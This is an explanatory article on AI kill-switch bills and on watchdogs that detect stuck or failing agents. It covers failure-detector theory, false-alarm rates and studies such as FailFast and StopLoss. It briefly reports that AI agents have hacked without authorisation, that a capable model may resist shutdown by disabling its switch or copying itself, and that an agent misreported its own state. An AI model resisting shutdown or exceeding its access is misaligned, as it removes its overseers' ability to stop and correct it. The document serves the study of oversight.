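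A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but it would have to obey the order in the meantime. Violating the emergency provisions could cost up to 20 million dollars per day, and violating other parts of the bill up to 2 million. However, a violation caused by a technical defect would not count if the company fixed the defect within 30 days of discovering it, so a company whose switch failed could avoid a penalty by repairing it. The draft does not require regular stop drills, which would reveal such a defect before an emergency, though the department might add them in its rules.

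### The Senate proposal

In September 2026, Senator John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, proposed the AI Emergency Button Act, which would require a kill switch in any advanced AI model sold in the United States (News, *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). The company would decide when to use the switch, whereas the House bill would let the government order a company to act.

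On 16 September, Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, objected, which blocked the request but did not defeat the bill. The day before, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) had reported that Congress had no timetable for voting on it. In October, IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* still described both the House and Senate bills as proposals.

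### Arguments for and against a required switch

Supporters point out that no US law requires developers to keep a working way to intervene. Lieu argues that this gap matters more now that AI systems take actions, such as financial transactions, as well as answering questions. He cites unauthorised hacking by AI agents as the reason for urgency in *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which supports the House bill, expects developers who can shut down their agents to release products faster and win customers in riskier markets.

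The most practical objection is that a shutdown could disrupt services that depend on the model. Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. The House bill's revenue threshold would exempt most makers of such software, but their software would still stop working if the model behind it were shut down. The draft partly addresses this by requiring the department to consider backups and the risk to critical infrastructure. A backup model also has to work with the agents that were using the old one, and somebody has to test that in advance.

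A second dispute is over who has the authority to stop a system. IT Brew asks whether the decision should belong to the software's vendor or to the customer that relies on it. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that under the House bill, the government could order a shutdown but couldn't carry it out directly; the company would do that. This leaves the customer's role unresolved. The customer knows whether an agent is halfway through a payment, while the vendor may see only requests for model output. An emergency order can't wait for every customer to finish, so agents must be able to lose access to their model at any moment without leaving work in an unsafe state.

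Critics also doubt that a switch would work. Jason Rebholz, who runs a company that tracks agents, told IT Brew that a universal switch is nearly impossible today and compared it to shutting down the whole internet. The House bill would require less, since each company would need to stop only its own system. Rebholz's objection is stronger for models that anyone can download, because the developer can't switch off copies on other people's computers.

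A different difficulty, raised in Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill*, is that a capable model may resist by disabling the switch or copying itself elsewhere. This is a reason to put the switch outside the agent's reach, as Control Room does for OpenAI's research jobs. A switch is still worth having because most failing agents are stuck or mistaken and do not resist.

### What the texts leave to the engineer

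Articles 14 and 15 of the AI Act, the joint guidance and the House draft set no detection rate, false alarm rate or stopping time for a watchdog. Press accounts of the NCSC's advice and of Kennedy's bill mention no such figures either.

| Text | Status | When to stop | How quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 15 | Binding, but not yet applicable | When the person overseeing the system decides to | No time given |
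| Joint guidance of six agencies | Voluntary | When a situation is uncertain | No time given |
| NCSC advice | Voluntary and interim | When an agent behaves unexpectedly | "Immediately", without a figure |
| House bill | Proposed | When the government orders it after a covered incident | No time given; department rules could add one |

The joint guidance does not specify how well a watchdog must perform. For example, one watchdog might catch 90% of failing runs, interrupt 1% of healthy ones and stop an agent within 5 seconds, while another catches 30%, interrupts 20% and takes 10 minutes. The guidance has no criterion for deciding which of them is good enough. A European regulator could object that the second does not provide effective oversight, but it would have to base its case on words such as "appropriate" and "proportionate".

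A single figure set in law would not suit every agent. A ten-minute delay is harmless for an agent that summarises documents but far too long for one that makes payments. Technical standards or department rules could set different figures for different uses. Until they do, developers have to choose their own. The hardest to choose is how many healthy runs a watchdog may interrupt, because "unexpected" behaviour and "uncertain" situations include many runs in which the agent is only slow or has found an unusual way to do its job.

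## How can a monitor tell a broken agent from a slow or unusual one?

Suppose the Lisbon agent has sent a booking request to the hotel, and the watchdog has received no heartbeat for two minutes. The agent's process may have crashed, or it may still be waiting for a slow hotel to reply. Engineers studied what a watchdog can infer from missing heartbeats for decades before language models existed. Their results cover only part of the problem for agents, because a broken agent often keeps sending heartbeats.

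### Crashed or slow?

In *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (1985), Fischer, Lynch and Paterson studied processes that have to agree on a decision by exchanging messages, such as databases that must all record a transaction or all discard it. They assumed that messages can take any length of time to arrive, processes can run at any speed, and no process has a clock for timeouts. Under these assumptions, a process that hears nothing from another can't tell whether the other has stopped or is just very slow, because either would explain any length of silence.

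They proved that no method can then guarantee a decision if even one process might stop. The proof assumes, rather than shows, that a stopped process can't be told from a slow one. Real systems have clocks and can often rely on time limits. If the hotel guarantees a reply within 90 seconds, a silence of 91 seconds means something has failed. But nobody can guarantee how long an agent will need for a task it has never done, so a timeout on a whole run is always partly a guess.

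Chandra and Toueg (1996), in *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems*, accepted that a failure detector will make mistakes and defined two properties for grading it. Completeness means the detector eventually suspects every crashed process and keeps suspecting it. Accuracy limits false suspicions of healthy processes. The strictest form allows none, and the weakest requires only that the detector eventually stop suspecting at least one healthy process. Two grades of completeness and four of accuracy give eight classes of detector.

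A failure detector needs to be accurate as well as complete, since one that suspects every process is complete but useless. Likewise, a watchdog that stops every run catches all the broken ones, so a watchdog's detection rate means little without its false alarm rate.

Chandra and Toueg also outline a detector that, when it hears from a process it had suspected, clears the process and waits longer next time. This works only because a suspected process can keep running and sending messages. An older system, Isis, forced any process it wrongly suspected to crash, which made the suspicion true. Similarly, if a watchdog kills every run it flags, a developer can't tell from its log whether any of those runs would have succeeded. To measure the false alarm rate, the developer has to let some flagged runs finish, perhaps one in ten, in a setting where they can do no harm.

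### What the halting problem rules out

The halting problem is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input. A proof that goes back to Alan Turing's 1936 work shows that no program can do this correctly in every case. If such a checker existed, someone could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of the result. The program would loop forever if the result was "stops" and stop if the result was "loops", so the checker would be wrong either way.

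No watchdog can therefore predict, for every possible agent, whether a run will end. It can still predict correctly in many cases, and the harness can find out whether a run ends within 500 steps by letting it take 500 steps. If each step also has a time limit, a step limit ends every run without predicting anything, but it can't show whether a run stopped at step 500 would have finished at step 501.

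Even if a monitor could always predict whether an agent will halt, the user still wouldn't know whether the agent had done the task correctly. An agent asked to book a hotel could halt without booking one, or after booking the wrong night.

### Measuring suspicion on a scale

Hayashibara, Défago and colleagues (2004), in *The φ Accrual Failure Detector*, replaced the yes-or-no verdict with a degree of suspicion. Their detector records the intervals between recent heartbeats and calculates their average and spread. Assuming that the intervals follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), it then works out how likely a healthy process is to be this late:

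φ = −log<sub>10</sub>(probability that a heartbeat would come this late).

Suppose heartbeats arrive every 10 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 2 seconds.

| Time since the last heartbeat | Chance that a heartbeat would come this late | φ |
|---|---|---|
| 10.0 seconds | 50% | 0.3 |
| 12.6 seconds | 10% | 1 |
| 14.7 seconds | 1% | 2 |
| 16.2 seconds | 0.1% | 3 |

Different values of φ can trigger different responses. In an example from Hayashibara and colleagues, a coordinator first stops sending new jobs to a silent worker, then gives the worker's unfinished jobs to others, and finally removes it from the list of workers.

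φ measures how unusual the silence is, which differs from the probability of a crash. A process that sends a heartbeat every 10 seconds sends 8,640 a day. If 1% of them arrive late enough to reach φ = 2, a watchdog that acts at that level will be wrong about 86 times a day, even if the process never crashes.

The formula can also underestimate long delays. Hayashibara and colleagues sent heartbeats from Switzerland to Japan about ten times a second for a week. Neither computer failed, but the network lost about 0.4% of the messages, including 1,093 in a row, so a healthy computer appeared silent for about two minutes. Single lost messages kept causing false suspicions until the threshold was raised to between 8 and 12. At φ = 8, the formula puts the chance that a suspicion is false at one in 100 million, even though messages were routinely lost. Developers should therefore choose the threshold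 based on the false alarms they observe.

Like a simple heartbeat timeout, this detector misses a looping agent, because each heartbeat arrives on time and φ stays low.

### Why most alarms can be false

To catch loops and other active failures, a watchdog has to judge what the agent does, and these judgments are much less certain than those based on a missing heartbeat. Suppose 20 of an agent's 1,000 runs are broken. A watchdog that catches 90% of broken runs and flags 5% of healthy ones will catch 18 of the 20 but also flag 49 of the 980 healthy runs, so only 27% of its 67 alarms will be real.

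The same watchdog's alarms become less trustworthy as the agent becomes more reliable, and published results can hide this because agents fail often on benchmarks. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested FailFast, a small language model that reads a coding agent's task and its last eight steps. The main agent in the test, built on Qwen3.6-27B, failed a third of its tasks. With a threshold set to stop about 5% of the runs that would have succeeded, FailFast caught 30.5% of the failing runs, and 76% of its alarms were real. If the agent failed only 2% of its tasks and the 5% and 30.5% rates stayed the same, only about 11% of the alarms would be real.

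A longer run gives a watchdog more chances to raise a false alarm. If it wrongly flags 0.1% of healthy steps, and these errors are independent, it will flag 1 − 0.999<sup>500</sup> ≈ 39% of healthy 500-step runs at least once. To flag only 1% of those runs, it would need a false alarm rate of about 0.002% per step.

A developer can avoid this calculation by setting the threshold on whole runs, but that threshold may not suit new tasks. In *StopLoss*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to score a coding agent's three most recent steps, at step 5 and every third step after that. They chose a threshold that would stop at most 5% of the successful runs in a calibration set. On new runs by GPT-5.6 Luna, this threshold stopped 1.0% of successful runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, and 27.8% on the harder SWE-bench Pro.

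Most of the increase probably came from healthy runs receiving higher scores on Pro, which is one explanation Liang and colleagues consider. They also suggest that longer runs on Pro may have contributed, since each check is another chance to cross the threshold. But the median successful run had 16 steps on Pro and 13 on Verified, a difference of only one check.

### When is an alarm worth acting on?

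A watchdog can be useful even if most of its alarms are false. The reasoning is the same as for an agent deciding whether to continue after a bad tool result. Let *p* now be the chance that a run is broken, *C* the cost of stopping a healthy run, and *L* the loss avoided by stopping a broken one. Stopping is worthwhile on average if

*p* > *C*/(*C* + *L*).

If a wrong stop costs 20 dollars and stopping a broken run avoids a loss of 180 dollars, the threshold is 20/200 = 10%. The watchdog with 67 alarms is above this threshold because 27% of its alarms are real. Stopping all 67 runs avoids losses of 18 × 180 = 3,240 dollars and costs 49 × 20 = 980 dollars. But if stopping a broken run avoided a loss of only 20 dollars, the threshold would be 50%, and stopping at every alarm would lose money.

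A pause that costs 2 dollars lowers the threshold to 2/182 ≈ 1%. Because 2% of runs are broken, this would justify pausing every run if pausing a broken run always avoided the full loss. But a pause avoids the loss only if someone then finds the fault. If reviewers recognise just one in ten of the broken runs that are paused, the average loss avoided falls to 18 dollars and the threshold returns to 10%.

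Liang and colleagues derive a similar rule for computing costs alone. Early stopping lowers the cost per solved task only if *g* > *m* + *r*, where *g* is the share of the agent's cost that stopping avoids, *m* is the monitor's cost as a share of the agent's, and *r* is the share of successful runs lost. When Claude Opus 5 judged runs by Claude Sonnet 4.6 on Verified, it ranked failing runs better than any other monitor in the study. It avoided 16% of the agent's cost, but its calls cost 45% as much as the agent, so the cost per solved task rose by 35%.

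StopLoss uses far fewer resources. The table gives results for its main version, with run counts calculated from the reported percentages.

| Benchmark and agent | Failing runs stopped | Successful runs stopped | Change in cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified, GPT-5.6 Luna | 6 of 119 | 3 of 306 | −4.5% |
| Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 of 99 | 0 of 326 | +0.2% |
| Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna | 30 of 69 | 40 of 144 | −24.2% |
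| Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21 of 106 | 9 of 107 | −30.6% |

On Pro with GPT-5.6 Luna, StopLoss stopped more runs that would have succeeded than runs that would have failed. The cost per solved task still fell by 24%, because total spending fell by about 45% and the number of solved tasks by only 28%. This measure counts a lost success only as lost computing money. A user who needed those 40 problems fixed would set *C* much higher, and the monitor might then do more harm than good.

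### A healthy run looks different for each agent

A watchdog also needs an estimate of *p*, which depends on knowing what healthy runs look like. Dubey calibrated the telemetry monitor on healthy runs by Qwen2.5 7B, then applied it to Llama 3.1 8B with the same tasks, tools and fault-injection plan. The monitor flagged 75% of Llama's healthy runs and ranked a failing run above a healthy one only 53% of the time, where 50% is chance. After recalibration on Llama's own healthy runs, it ranked the failing run higher 89% of the time. Llama's failures were therefore detectable, but the monitor calibrated on Qwen had flagged Llama's normal behaviour as faulty.

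Recalibration doesn't always solve the problem. In one set of high-temperature runs, the monitor flagged 36% of healthy runs even though Dubey had calibrated it at the same temperature. Healthy runs probably vary so much at this setting that a small sample doesn't show their full range.

Dubey's monitor takes seconds to recalibrate but needs at least 15 healthy runs. Someone has to confirm that those runs are healthy, and may have to do so again whenever the model, tools or settings change. If a test on 15 more healthy runs raised no alarms, the true false alarm rate could still be as high as 18%.

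Monitors trained on failed runs may transfer better to other agents, but the evidence is mixed. FailFast was trained only on runs by Qwen3.6-27B. With new thresholds for each agent, it caught 27% of failing runs by Gemma 4 31B and 23% by Gemini 3 Flash at the 5% setting, not far below its 30.5% on Qwen. StopLoss was trained only on GPT runs and stopped none of Claude's 99 failing runs on Verified, even after Liang and colleagues recalibrated its threshold on Claude runs.

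Dubey's monitor also misses slow drift, as described earlier. Comparing each step with the original task helps a little, but it can flag a legitimate change of plan. If a strike grounds all flights, a good travel agent will start looking at trains, and its steps will look less and less like the original flight search.

### Limits that adapt to the task

A developer can try to allow for slow work by giving each task its own limit. The φ detector makes a similar adjustment for heartbeats. *Phi Accrual Failure Detector*, part of the documentation for the data-storage product Hazelcast, explains that a slower or less reliable network raises the average and spread of the intervals between heartbeats, so the detector allows a longer silence. A harness can do the same for whole runs by setting the step limit just high enough to cover 99% of past successful runs on similar tasks.

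An adaptive limit can also hide a gradual fault. If a memory leak makes the hotel tool a little slower each day, the recent average rises too and the delay never looks unusual, so the developer also needs a fixed upper limit. Unusual tasks are another problem, because a harness that has handled only short trips has no comparable runs on which to base a limit for a ten-city tour.

Length is also weak evidence of failure. At the 5% setting, a rule based only on step count caught 20% of Qwen3.6-27B's failing runs, compared with FailFast's 30.5%. For the weaker Qwen3.5-9B, both methods caught the same share, but FailFast acted earlier and saved 16% of all tokens, compared with 11% for the step-count rule. Liang and colleagues compared runs at points where they had cost about the same, and there the step count ranked failing runs no better than chance. An adaptive limit can show that a run is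 long for its kind, but it can't distinguish a long run that is failing from one that is about to succeed.

### Verified milestones

Progress is a better sign than activity that an agent is working properly. A monitor can measure progress by verified milestones, which are results that something other than the agent confirms, such as a flight booking that appears in the airline's records. An agent that keeps repeating a search reaches no new milestones, even if it keeps sending heartbeats.

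Wang and colleagues used this idea to train FailFast. They replayed each agent's commands and, after each change to the code, measured how many of the tests the task was meant to fix now passed. FailFast can't run those hidden tests while the agent works, so they trained it to estimate that number from the text of the run. It combines this estimate with its prediction of the final outcome and the number of steps taken.

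Milestones can also stop an agent from finishing too early. *When May an Agent Stop?* (2026) tested a rule that lets an agent end its run only if it has evidence that the task is complete. In 66 simulated runs with something still missing, the rule led to a successful recovery in 18, and 17 of these then finished with the necessary evidence. In 66 runs with nothing missing, it never made the agent continue needlessly. The tools were synthetic and each run allowed only three more tool calls, so the results are weak evidence about long tasks.

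A stuck agent and a slow one can look the same between two milestones. A coding agent, for example, may spend 40 steps investigating a bug before a single edit makes all the tests pass. A developer could apply the φ formula to the time between milestones, but the formula needs many samples. Hayashibara and colleagues normally used 1,000 intervals, whereas a trip to Lisbon may have only three milestones.

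An agent that uses an unusual method may also miss a milestone the developer expected. If the Lisbon agent buys a package deal, the hotel's website may not show a separate booking. Milestones should therefore describe outcomes the user needs, such as a confirmed room for the night of 12 March, and leave the method open.

### Asking the agent

A monitor can also ask the agent whether it can still finish. *BAGEN* (2026) tested a policy that asks the model for an estimate at each turn and ends the run if the answer is "impossible". Depending on the model, this saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs and lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. It saved almost nothing on a set of short search tasks, because most runs ended before the model predicted failure. *BAGEN* also found that models often predicted failure late or kept predicting success throughout.

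An agent's report on its own state also depends on the beliefs that may be causing the failure. The agent that renamed its own chat account, for example, kept reporting that it was waiting for a reply. A harness can instead ask a question whose answer it can check, such as which night the hotel room is for, and compare the reply with the hotel's records. It should put the question to a copy of the agent's context so that the question doesn't affect the run. A wrong reply can reveal that the agent has lost track of its task, but an agent that answers correctly may still be looping.

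Developers who run the model themselves can examine its internal activity instead. *Doomed from the Start* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the numbers a model computes as it processes its context. The classifiers could predict failure from the first round, and stopping the runs they flagged cut generated tokens by 60% on one benchmark and 55% on another while keeping 90% of successful runs. The method makes several early checks and divides the permitted loss of successful runs among them. With five checks, each would have to keep about 98% of the successful runs that reach it, since 0.98<sup>5</sup> ≈ 90%.

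A prediction from the first round probably often reflects how hard the task is, since the agent has had little time to make a mistake. It may be enough to save money by stopping runs that are unlikely to succeed, but it can't distinguish a malfunctioning agent from a working one with a hard task. The distinction matters because a restart may help a malfunctioning agent, while a hard task may need a stronger model.

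A predictor can also wait until it has enough evidence. *Divergent Paths* (2026) ended a run early only when the predictor was at least 90% confident of success or failure. On two tool-use benchmarks, this ended 45% and 37% of runs early and saved 20% and 16% of all steps. The predictor was right about 84% and 90% of the runs ended early. A watchdog would save fewer steps, because a run that is predicted to succeed still has to finish the user's task.

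### Pausing and asking a person

A pause gives the watchdog time to gather more evidence before it decides. If a tool is slow, its reply may arrive during the pause. A pause alone doesn't help identify a looping agent, which will be in the same state when it resumes, so someone or something has to examine the run. The monitor for OpenAI's persistent model leaves the decision to the user. Each additional pause also makes it more likely that a hotel hold will expire or that the user will have to return to the computer.

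If a watchdog stops a run that would have succeeded, saving the unfinished work makes a second attempt more likely to succeed. Wang and colleagues tested this with FailFast set to stop about 25% of the runs that would have succeeded. Qwen3.6-27B failed in 27.5% of the wrongly stopped runs when it restarted from nothing, but in only 8.8% when it could inspect and reuse the code changes from the first attempt. Saving those changes immediately, instead of waiting for the agent to finish its current ones, raised the failure rate to 18.8%.

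With the saved changes, the agent's overall success rate rose from 66.6% to 71.8%, but the agent used 44% more tokens. Restarting from scratch raised the rate only to 66.8%. Saving changes works because a coding agent's changes, unlike payments, are easy to copy and discard.

A person can judge an unusual method better than a fixed rule can, especially if that person set the task. But if each of the 67 alarms in the earlier example takes ten minutes to review, the reviewer spends more than 11 hours to find at most 18 broken runs. After dozens of false alarms, the reviewer may also start approving runs without reading them, as people did with commands in Anthropic's test.

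The alarm may also point to the wrong part of the run. Zhao and colleagues examined 78 failed banking runs with a wrong or missing action and found that the first mistake came a median of four required steps before the failure. An early mistake led to about three more on average. A reviewer who reads only the steps around the alarm may therefore see reasonable responses to an earlier false assumption.

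Even a reviewer who reads the whole run can't tell from the record alone that a believable price is false, so the review screen should show current information from the airline and the hotel next to the agent's claims. If the hotel's information isn't online, the reviewer may have to phone the hotel.
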